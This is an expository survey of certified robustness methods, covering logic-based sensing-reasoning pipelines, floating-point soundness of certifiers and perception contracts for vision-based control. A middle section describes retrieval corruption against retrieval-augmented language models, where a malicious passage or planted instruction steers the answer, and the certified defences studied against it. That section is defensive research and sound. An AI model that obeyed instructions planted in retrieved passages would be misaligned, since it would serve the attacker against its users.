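When several models answer different questions about the same image, a system can check their answers against each other. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) certified the robustness of such systems in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, first posted in 2020 as *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*. Several neural networks, called sensors, each output the probability that some statement about the input is true. A reasoning component combines these probabilities using logical rules and outputs the probability of a conclusion.

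The pipeline is robust with limits C and E if an input change of size at most C moves the final probability by at most E. This follows from two separate guarantees:

- **Sensing:** an input change of at most C moves the probability from sensor i by at most Cᵢ.
- **Reasoning:** if each sensor's probability moves by at most Cᵢ, the final probability moves by at most E.

The argument does not require any sensor to be unaffected by the attack, so it works when all of them read the same image. It may be pessimistic, like the separate limits on the camera's edges. Yang and colleagues obtain the sensing limits by randomized smoothing.

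For the reasoning, they mainly use a Markov logic network, which is a set of rules, each with a weight that determines the penalty for breaking it. One of their examples has separate sensors for stop signs, the word "STOP" and octagons. Its two rules are that a stop sign is an octagon and that a sign with the word "STOP" is a stop sign.

Suppose the certificates guarantee probabilities of at least 0.3 for the stop sign, 0.9 for the word and 0.9 for the octagon. The stop-sign sensor alone can't certify the sign, because 0.3 is below 0.5. The network considers every combination of true and false. It multiplies the sensors' probabilities and reduces the result for each broken rule, here by a factor of 10:

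| Stop sign | Word | Octagon | Product of probabilities | Broken rules | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.243 | 0 | 0.2430 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.027 | 1 | 0.0027 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.027 | 0 | 0.0270 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.003 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.567 | 1 | 0.0567 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.063 | 1 | 0.0063 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.063 | 0 | 0.0630 |
| No | No | No | 0.007 | 0 | 0.0070 |

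The rows with a stop sign sum to 0.273 and all the rows sum to 0.406, so the probability of a stop sign is 0.273/0.406 ≈ 0.67. With these rules, raising any sensor's probability raises the result, so 0.67 is the lowest possible value and the stop sign is certified.

To hide the sign, an attacker would have to fool the other sensors too. If the certificates allowed the outputs of the word and octagon sensors to fall to 0.5, the result would be 0.3 again, and the rules would add no robustness.

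### Why exact certification is hard

Three sensors give 8 combinations, but 25 give more than 33 million. Adding up the weights is #P-complete in general, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

One might hope to check robustness without computing the probability itself. Yang and colleagues prove that this is no easier. Suppose we multiply the weight of every row with a stop sign by eᵝ. The probability becomes

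0.273eᵝ / (0.133 + 0.273eᵝ),

where 0.133 is the total for the rows without a stop sign. As β grows, this follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the probability is 0.5, at eᵝ = 0.133/0.273. A robustness checker can tell us whether a small change in β moves the result by less than a given amount. By asking it repeatedly, we can find the steepest point, which gives us the ratio of the two totals and therefore the original probability. A fast robustness checker would thus solve the counting problem too, so checking robustness is #P-hard.

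### A bound that can be computed

Yang and colleagues therefore assume the rule set is simple enough to compute the two totals for any sensor values. The remaining problem is to find the worst sensor values within the certified ranges.

Suppose the stop-sign sensor can output anything from 0.3 to 0.9, while the other two stay at 0.9. The total for rows with a stop sign, Z₁, then runs from 0.273 to 0.819, and the total for all rows, Z₂, from 0.406 to 0.838. Dividing the smallest Z₁ by the largest Z₂ gives a lower bound of 0.33 on Z₁/Z₂, although the true minimum is 0.67. The bound is loose because it sets the stop-sign sensor to 0.3 in Z₁ but to 0.9 in Z₂.

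To reduce this mismatch, the method takes logarithms and adds the same term to both totals. If ε is the change in the sensor's output and λ is any fixed number, then

ln(Z₁/Z₂) ≥ min(ln Z₁ + λε) − max(ln Z₂ + λε′).

The added terms cancel when ε and ε′ are equal, so the bound is valid for every λ. A well-chosen λ compensates when they differ, and here λ = −1.8 recovers the exact minimum of 0.67. If there are several sensors, each has its own λ. A program can search for good values and stop at any time, because every value it tries gives a sound bound.

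The program considers only values of λ for which both expressions always rise or always fall with each sensor's output, so it can evaluate them just at the ends of the ranges. The paper gives these values as λ ≥ 0 and λ ≤ −1. That is correct if ε is the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), but not if ε is the change in probability, as in the printed formula.

### What the rules add

The main image test used 12 types of German road sign, with 3,888 test images. Besides the signs themselves, the system had 13 detectors for attributes such as shape, which makes 25 sensors. The baseline was a smoothed classifier without rules. The table gives the share of images certified to keep the correct label, using the best noise level for each method:

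| Largest change (Euclidean length) | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The rules helped at every size, but the gain shrank from 5.2 percentage points to 0.8. Certifying an image took 5.4 seconds, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

Yang and colleagues emphasise a larger gap. With the weakest smoothing noise and a change of 0.50, the baseline certified nothing and the pipeline certified 73.2%. But the baseline also reached 73.2% with stronger noise, so this gap mostly shows that the pipeline depends less on choosing the right noise level.

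Another test extracted share prices, percentage changes and gains from 4,810 news articles. The rules required the prices on two consecutive days to agree with the reported change. When each sensor's probability could move by up to 0.9, the rules raised the certified proportion from 38.4% to 58.8%. This result covers only the reasoning step, because Yang and colleagues had no good way to certify the text models used as sensors and assumed the limits on their outputs.

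The 2020 version also tested attacks that reach only some of the sensors. On a set of primate photos, it certified over 50% of cases with half the sensors under attack. That result depends on the other half being unaffected, an assumption that needs its own justification if all the sensors read the same photo.

CARE, the system from Zhang and colleagues, handles larger rule sets. It trains another neural network to approximate the reasoning, with a running time that grows linearly with the number of rules, and then smooths the whole pipeline. A poor approximation can lower accuracy but can't invalidate the smoothing certificate. These are the certified accuracies:

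| Task | Allowed change | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in photos | Length 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Words in images | Length 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Road signs | Length 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malware in PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

The gain was largest for words. The rules there list which letter appears in each position of each known word, so a few correct letters can be enough to identify the word. On road signs, the earlier method left less room for improvement.

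*COLEP* (2024) also computes upper and lower limits on each label's probability after the reasoning step and uses them to certify sets of possible labels.

### When rules hurt

Rules can also spread an error from one sensor to the conclusion. Suppose the stop-sign sensor is certified to stay at 0.7 or above, which is enough on its own to certify the conclusion. If the octagon sensor can fall to 0.1 and the word sensor to 0.5, the same rules count the missing octagon as evidence against the stop sign. This reduces the guaranteed probability to 0.45, which is too low to certify the conclusion.

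The problem is worst when a conclusion needs every sensor to be right. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that reads several handwritten digits and adds them up, so one misread digit makes the sum wrong. With changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the paper verified 90.6% of sums of two digits but only 76.7% of sums of five.

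Most of this drop comes from the task itself. If each digit is robust about 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are robust about 78% of the time. A slower method with exact bounds for the addition step verified 78.3%, so the faster method's looser bounds account for only 1.6 percentage points of the drop.

Manginas and colleagues turn the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, attach it to the networks and run an ordinary verifier on the combined system. They also tested this on images from a car's camera. One network detects red lights and stopped cars ahead, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require the car to brake for a red light or a stopped car. The method verified 82.6% of images for changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel, about a fortieth of a brightness level, but none for changes of up to 0.001.

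This property only requires the two networks' outputs to satisfy the rules, so the outputs can still be wrong. For example, if an altered image made the first network miss a red light and the second one accelerate, the rules would still be satisfied.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) studies a system that recognises attributes such as colour and shape, then computes the probability of each class from them. Chen and Zhao prove that the class probabilities change by no more than the sum of the changes in the attribute probabilities. The reasoning step therefore adds no fragility, as the post-processing property of distributional guarantees implies. But if each of ten attributes can shift by 0.05, the bound allows the class probabilities to shift by up to 0.5.

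A single wrong attribute can also make the correct class lose its lead. A no-entry sign is red and round with a slash, and if an attack turns "red" into "blue", almost no evidence for "no entry" remains. Chen and Zhao therefore also assign each class attribute combinations that differ from its usual ones in a few places, much as an error-correcting code does. They prove that this trades off robustness against accuracy on unaltered images.

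### Answers from separate passages

For some systems built around language models, it is more realistic to assume that an attacker controls only a few inputs. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker who gets one malicious web page into the results can control the answer if the model reads all the passages together.

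*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers by a fixed rule. A malicious passage can contain anything, but it affects only one answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the rule is a majority vote. Suppose one of ten passages may be malicious. If one option leads by more than one vote among the nine genuine passages, the malicious passage can't change the result. This is the earlier voting condition, except that the count excludes the attacker's vote.

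Free text is harder because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One of the paper's rules extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords, without access to the passages.

Suppose a keyword needs at least two mentions to be kept, and one passage is malicious. Any keyword with at least two mentions in the genuine answers is kept, and any keyword with none is left out. The attacker can only control whether keywords with exactly one genuine mention are kept. The certifier runs the model on every possible selection of those keywords and checks every final answer. If there are more than about 15 such keywords, it skips this check and counts the question as not certified.

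This guarantee covers the final answer even though nobody has analysed the language model, because only a finite number of prompts can reach the last step. The guarantee holds only if the model gives the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. The certifier also needs the genuine passages and the correct answer, so it can measure robustness on a test set but can't certify answers in live use.

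Here are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, with one malicious passage out of ten. The first row uses the vote and the others use keywords:

| Task | No defence, no attack | Defence, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

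The defence lowered accuracy only slightly on questions but lowered scores by about 10 points on biographies, where keywords lose more of the information. Later tests in *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found larger drops for the keyword method. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points on each of the two sets of short questions, and the biography score fell from 81 to 61.

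Certified accuracy falls as the number of malicious passages grows, and reaches zero when they make up half of the total. If only one passage contains the answer, one malicious passage can cancel it out. Questions that need facts from several passages pose the same problem as sums of several digits. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting the others into parts.

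Newer methods keep more accuracy but offer weaker guarantees. Shen and colleagues use a second model to check which of the separate answers contradict each other. They then give the language model the largest group of documents without contradictions, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on recent news was 76% without an attack, compared with 77% for the undefended system, and at least 70% with a malicious instruction in one of ten documents. The 70% figure was measured against particular attacks, so it is not a certified minimum.

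The theorem shows that the chosen group is very likely to contain no malicious document if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, there are enough documents, and the contradiction checker rarely errs. With eight genuine documents out of ten, the probability that the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below 6.25%. The checker's overall error rate on a standard test is about 9%, although that figure includes other kinds of mistake.

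In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate language model. They represent each change as a vector and discard documents whose vectors are far from their median, in a version defined for vectors. The method provably selects only genuine documents if these are in the majority and the malicious documents' vectors are far enough away. Quan and colleagues don't claim that every false document meets the second condition.

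*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the majority over groups of passages instead of single passages, which is a stricter requirement. Ten passages form 45 pairs. Two malicious passages leave 28 clean pairs, still a majority, but three leave only 21. The method picks a central group and gives the language model a weighted average of that group's embeddings. With 20% of the passages poisoned, it answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

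Tan and colleagues adapt the center smoothing proof to bound how far malicious passages can move the selected group's embedding. This doesn't yet bound the system's output, because the language model still turns the embedding into an answer, and nobody has bounded how much that answer can change.

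## What does the bound guarantee when the output steers a machine?

When a model's output steers a machine, it also affects which image the camera takes next. If an altered image makes the car brake slightly too hard, the gap to the vehicle ahead changes, and the next image may differ from the expected one by far more than ε. The certificate for the first image doesn't cover it. A bound for one image therefore doesn't guarantee anything by itself about a whole drive. To get a guarantee for the drive, we need a bound at every position the car might reach and a way to add up the effects.

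### How errors build up

Suppose the car tries to keep a gap of 36 metres behind a vehicle driving at constant speed. At each step, the code estimates the gap and corrects a fifth of the deviation it sees. If s(t) is the true gap and r(t) is the error in the estimate, then

s(t+1) = s(t) − 0.2 × (s(t) + r(t) − 36).

Subtracting 36 from both sides gives a new deviation of 0.8 times the old one, minus 0.2 × r(t). Let e(t) be the size of the deviation. If the estimate is never off by more than 2.5 metres, e(t+1) ≤ 0.8 × e(t) + 0.5. The general form is

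e(t+1) ≤ a·e(t) + b,

where a is the share of the old deviation that remains and b is the most that a new image can add. If the car starts with no deviation, applying this t times gives

e(t) ≤ b(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹) = b(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a), for a ≠ 1.

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the deviation stays below 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 metres however long the car drives. With a = 1.1 and the same b, the bound reaches about 28.6 metres after 20 steps and keeps growing. The model's certificate affects only b, and a depends on the controller and the car's motion, so a more robust model can slow this growth but can't stop it.

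The value of b also depends on where the car is, because a one-pixel error changes the distance estimate more at long range. Suppose the model's estimates are exact on unaltered images, and a certificate limits the change in width to 2 pixels at every gap. The distance error then stays below 2.5 metres for gaps up to 41 metres. With a = 0.8, the gap stays between 33.5 and 38.5 metres, so this error limit always holds. This range is an invariant, a set of states that the system can't leave. With a = 1.1, the bound on the gap passes 41 metres at the eighth step. From then on b may exceed 0.5, so even the figure of 28.6 metres is no longer guaranteed.

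### A controller that allows for every certified value

A controller can also take a range of values instead of a single estimate. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines randomized smoothing with such a controller to keep a car in the centre of its lane. The model uses images to estimate only one number, the cornering stiffness, which describes how well the tyres grip the road. The controller gets the car's position and heading from other measurements. It chooses the highest speed at which it can guarantee stability for every stiffness in the range.

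Let h be the median estimate over noisy copies of the image, and let l and u be the certified limits on that median for image changes up to ε. Suppose the true stiffness differs from h by at most β. The theorem guarantees that no image change up to ε can destabilise the car if the controller is safe for every stiffness from the smaller of l and h − β to the larger of u and h + β.

This works for any ε, because a larger ε only widens the range. But a wider range forces the car to slow down or even stop.

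The theorem computes the range from the unaltered image, which a car under attack doesn't have. Suppose β is 10 and the altered image gives an estimate of 80, with certified limits of 70 and 90 (in thousands of newtons per radian). The formula gives a range of 70 to 90. But the unaltered image could have given an estimate of 70, and the true value could then be 60. Widening the certified limits by β on each side fixes this, giving a range of 60 to 100.

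A second version classifies the weather or road surface and looks up the stiffness in a table. Its certificate allows the label to change to a more slippery condition, such as from light rain to snow. The controller would then receive a range of 20 to 40, although the true value is between 60 and 80. The proof requires the range to contain the true value, so it doesn't cover this case. Planning for a road more slippery than the real one is probably safe, but that needs a separate argument.

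In tests on images from a driving simulator, attacks raised an instability score from 0 to 200 for both the classifier and the version that estimates stiffness directly. With smoothing, the score under attack was 6 to 25 for the classifier, depending on the noise level, and 0 for the direct version. The direct version was much slower, at a speed of about 17 compared with 29 (the paper gives no unit), but it was just as slow without smoothing, so smoothing caused little of the difference.

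The attacks had a stated size of 255, while the certified sizes were between about 0.6 and 2.3. If the units are the same, the tests mostly show how the system performs under attacks larger than the guarantee covers.

### Stating what error the controller can tolerate

One can also start from the controller and work out which estimates are acceptable, as with the pose tolerances for aircraft. A perception contract specifies, for each true state, the estimates that would keep the system inside its invariant.

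The car's next gap must stay between 33.5 and 38.5 metres. If the true gap is 36 metres, the estimate can be off by up to 12.5 metres in either direction. If the true gap is 38.5 metres, the estimate can be up to 22.5 metres too high but only 2.5 metres too low, because a lower estimate would let the gap grow past the upper limit.

The camera's original certificate, which allows each edge to move by 4 pixels, meets the contract at 36 metres, where the estimate stays between 30 and 45 metres. At 38.5 metres, the same certificate allows an estimate of 31.7 metres, which is too low. The 2-pixel limit on the width meets the contract throughout the invariant.

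In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) prove that the system stays safe if the model meets its perception contract. They only test whether the model meets it, because nobody has a formal description of all the images a camera could take in a given situation.

Their program also finds the contract automatically. A learning algorithm proposes a logical formula that covers all the pairs of true and estimated values from a set of images. A verifier then checks that every estimate the formula allows would preserve the invariant. If an estimate would not, the verifier returns it as a counterexample and the algorithm proposes a new formula.

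Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, used a simpler form of contract for a simulated electric car that follows a lane. The car uses LaneNet, a network that reads colour images of 512 × 256 pixels. Later code turns its output into the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The method divides the possible positions and angles into cells and does the following for each one:

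1. It fits a linear formula to the estimates from sample images, which captures the typical bias.
2. It finds the nearest estimate to this typical value that would break the invariant.
3. It draws a circle around the typical value, just small enough to exclude every such estimate.

Hsieh and colleagues then replaced the vision system with a function that can return any value in the circle. They used CBMC, a tool that checks C code, to prove the resulting system safe. The invariant was that the car's tracking error, which combines distance and angle, never increases from one step to the next.

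They measured how often the real vision system's estimates fell inside the circle. In the finest grid, with 160 cells, the share was above 90% in several cells. Each cell had at least 300 images, so the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 90% confidence. That confidence applies to each cell separately, so the claim could fail in around 16 of the 160.

A share of 90% also doesn't mean that 90% of drives are safe. If each estimate independently had a 1% chance of falling outside the circle, a run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of including at least one such estimate. One bad estimate may not cause an accident, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

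The share was lowest near the centre of the lane, where the car is safest, because the recursion with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 guarantees a smaller deviation only when the current one is above 2.5 metres. Below that, a single error can increase the deviation, so the invariant "the deviation never increases" fails near the centre. The invariant "the deviation stays below 2.5 metres" still holds there.

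In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, an earlier version of this work, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by changing the definition of the error. When the error included only the distance from the lane centre, the low shares formed a band along the centre line. A farm robot that drives between crop rows showed a pattern similar to the car's.

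The sample images covered three types of road in daylight and at dawn, but no attacks. One could cover attacks too by requiring each estimate to lie inside the contract by more than the certified limit on its movement.

Later work looks for the conditions under which a contract holds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, analysed a landing aircraft (6 state variables) and a drone flying through gates (12 state variables). Their method identified conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks whether a guarantee built from sample runs still holds where the system is deployed. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, require the system to converge to its target as well as stay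 within a safe region.

A running system has only an estimate of its state, so it can't use a contract that takes the true state as input. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead maps each estimate to a set of possible errors, which the controller can use.

### Proving the error bound from the geometry of the camera

Proving that a vision system meets an error limit requires a mathematical model of how the scene produces the image. Such a model is feasible for a runway because its edges are straight lines of known size. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, wrote the camera's geometry as a neural network with hand-chosen weights. The network takes the aircraft's position and pitch and produces a black-and-white image of the runway.

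The method divides the possible states into regions. For each region, it computes which pixels the runway could occupy and blanks out the rest of the camera image. A second filter checks whether the remaining pixels form a runway as seen from that region. The region that passes gives a certified set of possible states. An ordinary trained network then estimates the state from the filtered image. If the estimate falls outside the certified set, the system uses the centre of the set instead.

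The error in the aircraft's estimated state is at most 4Lδ, where δ is the radius of a region in the coordinates of the runway's endpoints in the image, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the conversion from those coordinates to the state. The proof assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that no noise falls on pixels where the runway could appear from the true region. An attacker who could paint a second runway or alter those pixels would violate these assumptions.

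Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested this with a 640 × 480 pixel camera and a 30-centimetre model runway. Preparing the filters for 27 regions took about 9 hours. They recorded 1,320 images and reported the estimation error for two of them, 0.078 and 0.045, both within the bound. The theorem requires an exact match, but in these tests the program chose the region with the smallest mismatch.

*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) certifies all six numbers of an aircraft's pose from synthetic 200 × 200-pixel images. The true pose was inside the certified set for all 100 sampled images.

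Both methods certify one image at a time. They could supply the limit on r(t) in the recursion, but neither covers the controller or the aircraft's motion, which also affect whether the landing is safe.

### Verifying the loop from a few state variables

The most advanced proofs for whole control loops leave out the camera. Akinwande and colleagues verify systems in which a neural network computes the control action from the exact state. Their method, CLIPPER, combines all the time steps into one computation, then applies linear relaxation and branch-and-bound to it.

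Analysing the steps together matters because separate bounds can make a stable system look unstable. Suppose the gap's deviation lies between −1 and 1 metre and the estimates are exact. The controller's correction then lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If a verifier treats the correction as independent of the deviation, it computes a range of −1.2 to 1.2 for the next deviation, although the true range is −0.8 to 0.8. After 20 steps, the computed range would extend to about 38 metres in each direction, while the true range would shrink to about a centimetre.

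CLIPPER can also split a case at an intermediate time step instead of only at the start. With the same number of cases, this made the final set of possible states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test problems.

Akinwande and colleagues used 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables, 10 to 50 time steps and controllers with at most 512 hidden neurons. CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems whose requirements hold, and computed the reachable sets for the four whose requirements don't. The best earlier tool, CORA, solved eight of the 12, often with tighter sets. These are CLIPPER's results for some of the problems:

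| Problem | State variables | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 50 | Certified in 0.5 s |
| Controlling the attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | Certified in 3.5 s |
| Driving to a target position | 4 | 50 | Certified in 79 s |
| Avoiding an obstacle, standard network | 4 | 30 | Certified in 865 s |
| Avoiding an obstacle, robustly trained network | 4 | 30 | Certified in 106 s |
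| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 40 | Not solved |
| Stabilising a quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not solved |

None of the certified systems has more than six state variables. The proofs also apply to equations that advance in fixed time steps (0.1 seconds in the braking problem), not to the continuous motion of a real vehicle.

Making a component robust may make the whole system faster to certify. The two obstacle problems differ only in how the network was trained, and CLIPPER certified the one with the robustly trained network about eight times faster.

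The braking problem resembles the camera example, except that the network receives the exact gap. With a camera, the proof would also have to cover every image that could appear along the way. A single LaneNet image contains 393,216 numbers. In 2022, the largest images Hsieh and colleagues knew of in such a proof were 16 × 16 pixels, in black and white.

More recent methods try to connect the two kinds of proof. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, compute "interval images", each representing a set of images from a region of a synthetic 3D scene. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build a function that maps states to images and whose output a verifier can bound. Tools designed for state variables can then analyse the camera,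 the network and the motion together. Estornell and colleagues prove that the resulting sets contain every state the modelled system can reach, but they tested the method on benchmark control problems, not on real camera footage.

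## Does the certificate hold for the software that actually runs?

A certificate is a proof about a mathematical description of the pipeline, and the program in the car can differ from that description. Computers round numbers, and most proofs ignore this rounding. The certifier is also a program and can contain bugs. Someone also has to convert a requirement in metres into the scaled numbers that the network uses, and can make mistakes in the conversion.

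### Rounding at a threshold

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Most networks run in single precision, which uses 32 bits per number and keeps about seven decimal digits.

Suppose the camera's image is 1,000 pixels wide, and the network outputs the position of each edge of the vehicle as a fraction of that width. For one image it outputs 0.302 and 0.347. The vehicle is then 0.045 × 1,000 = 45 pixels wide in the image and 1440/45 = 32 metres away. If the car brakes only when the distance is below 32 metres, it should not brake here.

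Single precision can't store either fraction exactly. The program computes a width of about 45.000015 pixels and a distance of about 31.99999 metres, so it brakes. In double precision, with 64 bits per number, the same code computes a distance slightly over 32 metres and doesn't brake. The car could therefore brake even if a proof in exact arithmetic correctly showed that the distance never falls below 32 metres.

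The error is only about a hundredth of a millimetre, so a slightly larger margin would absorb it. But rounding errors are not always this small. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double. The order of operations matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both. Parallel processors can change the order from one run to the next.

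Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so they correctly bound the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that this is not enough to bound the output of the deployed network, and none of the eight verifiers they tested bounded it reliably. Interval arithmetic would be sound if it used the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed program, and that order never changed.

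### Counterexamples to an exact certificate

Lipschitz certificates are usually pessimistic, so their slack might absorb floating-point rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the formally verified certifier from Tobler and colleagues, which computes with exact fractions.

A search found 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers. Each counterexample was a pair of images within the certified distance of each other that got different labels when the network ran in single precision. The distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances used in the original evaluation, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around ordinary test images found no counterexamples.

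Murray then altered the digit classifier so that very large intermediate values cancelled out. In exact arithmetic this made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed at 98.33%, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For a similarly altered classifier of everyday objects, it refuted 370. The certifier can't distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it doesn't account for their rounding errors.

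### A certifier that allows for rounding

A program that rounds has no useful Lipschitz constant, so using a larger constant would not solve the problem. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately.

Suppose the program computes a certain lead for the winning class on image x. The exact lead may be smaller by up to E₁. Moving to another image within ε can reduce the exact lead by up to Lε. On that image, the computed lead may be smaller than the exact one by up to E₂. The label is therefore safe if

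computed lead at x − E₁ − Lε − E₂ > 0.

To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier works through the network one layer at a time. If D is the largest possible rounding error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α is roughly the most the layer can stretch its input and β is the rounding error the layer adds. The bound on the following car's deviation had the same form. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large for the format. The bound on each sum holds regardless of the order in which the computer adds the terms.

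Before deployment, an engineer can tighten the result by also running the network in double precision and measuring how much the two outputs differ. This measurement applies only to the original image, so the certifier still uses a proven bound for every other allowed image.

Murray compared this certifier with ERAN, a public verifier that also allows for floating-point rounding. The table gives the share of test images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly:

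| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, single precision | ERAN, exact | ERAN, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

ERAN adds an allowance for rounding to every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the network. The comparison even favours ERAN, because it covered a smaller set of changes and because the last column comes from a modified version that leaves out some of the rounding. ERAN's own single-precision setting certified almost nothing on four of the five models. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, and the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 on a graphics processor.

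CIFAR-10 lost the most because its images are large relative to the allowed change, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Without the double-precision measurements, CIFAR-10 would have lost 19 percentage points, while a network of the same design that classifies characters into 62 classes would have lost less than one.

Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in double precision, but neither could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU classifiers, and its guarantee doesn't cover processors that combine or reorder operations in nonstandard ways. For the camera, an engineer would also have to bound the rounding error in the subtraction and division that follow the network.

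One could instead verify the network's actual code with general-purpose tools. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several of them on 912 problems, with 15 minutes for each. The tools left most problems undecided, and 3% of all verdicts were wrong. The best tool, CBMC, solved 371 problems.

### Bugs in the certifier

The earlier certifier that accepted tied scores came with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. It adds an extra output that means "not robust" and certifies an image unless this output is the largest. To compute this output, the program adds to the score of each class except the winner the most that its gap to the winner could close, then keeps the highest result. But the code also leaves out every class tied with the winner. If all the scores are equal, no class remains, so the extra output becomes minus infinity and the program certifies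 the image for any ε.

Tobler and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose two scores are 0.9x and −0.9x. At x = 0 the scores are equal, and any negative input, however small, changes the winner. The extra output should have been 1.8ε, which is more than either score.

The replacement checks every class except the winner, and does not certify if the winner's lead over any of them is less than or equal to Lε. In a tie the lead is zero and Lε can't be negative, so the program never certifies a tie. The code also includes a formal statement that if the program returns "certified", no input within ε changes the label. The verification tool, Dafny, accepts the code only if it can prove this statement for every possible input, so it would reject code that skipped tied classes.

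The earlier program also underestimated Lipschitz constants for layers with very small weights, because it added a tiny number at one step to avoid dividing by zero. Tobler and colleagues shrank the weights of one layer in a digit classifier and enlarged those of the next to compensate. The program then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of up to 1.58. The researchers found changes within that distance that altered the classification of 8,682 of the certified images.

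Even without this bug, the program's method approaches the true constant from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. The replacement approaches it from above, so stopping early only makes the certificate more pessimistic. With exact fractions, the replacement took 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 model. Murray reduced this to about 20 seconds by doing most of the arithmetic in double precision and adding a proven bound on the rounding error.

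The test suite *SoundnessBench* (2024) exposed bugs in three other well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It contains networks trained to give wrong answers on 206 chosen inputs but to withstand ordinary attacks, so a verifier that certifies such a network as safe must contain an error.

A verifier can also write out its proof for a smaller program to check, so that users need to trust only the checker. Marabou can do this for some kinds of network, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Another checker uses exact arithmetic but is slower.

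### From metres to the network's numbers

Scaling can change what a certificate means because of the embedding gap between a program's real-world quantities and a network's numbers. If a program divides pixel values by 255, a limit of 0.01 on changes to the network's input allows a change of about 2.5 brightness levels. If the program also divides by a standard deviation of 0.25, as image programs often do, the same limit allows only about 0.6 levels.

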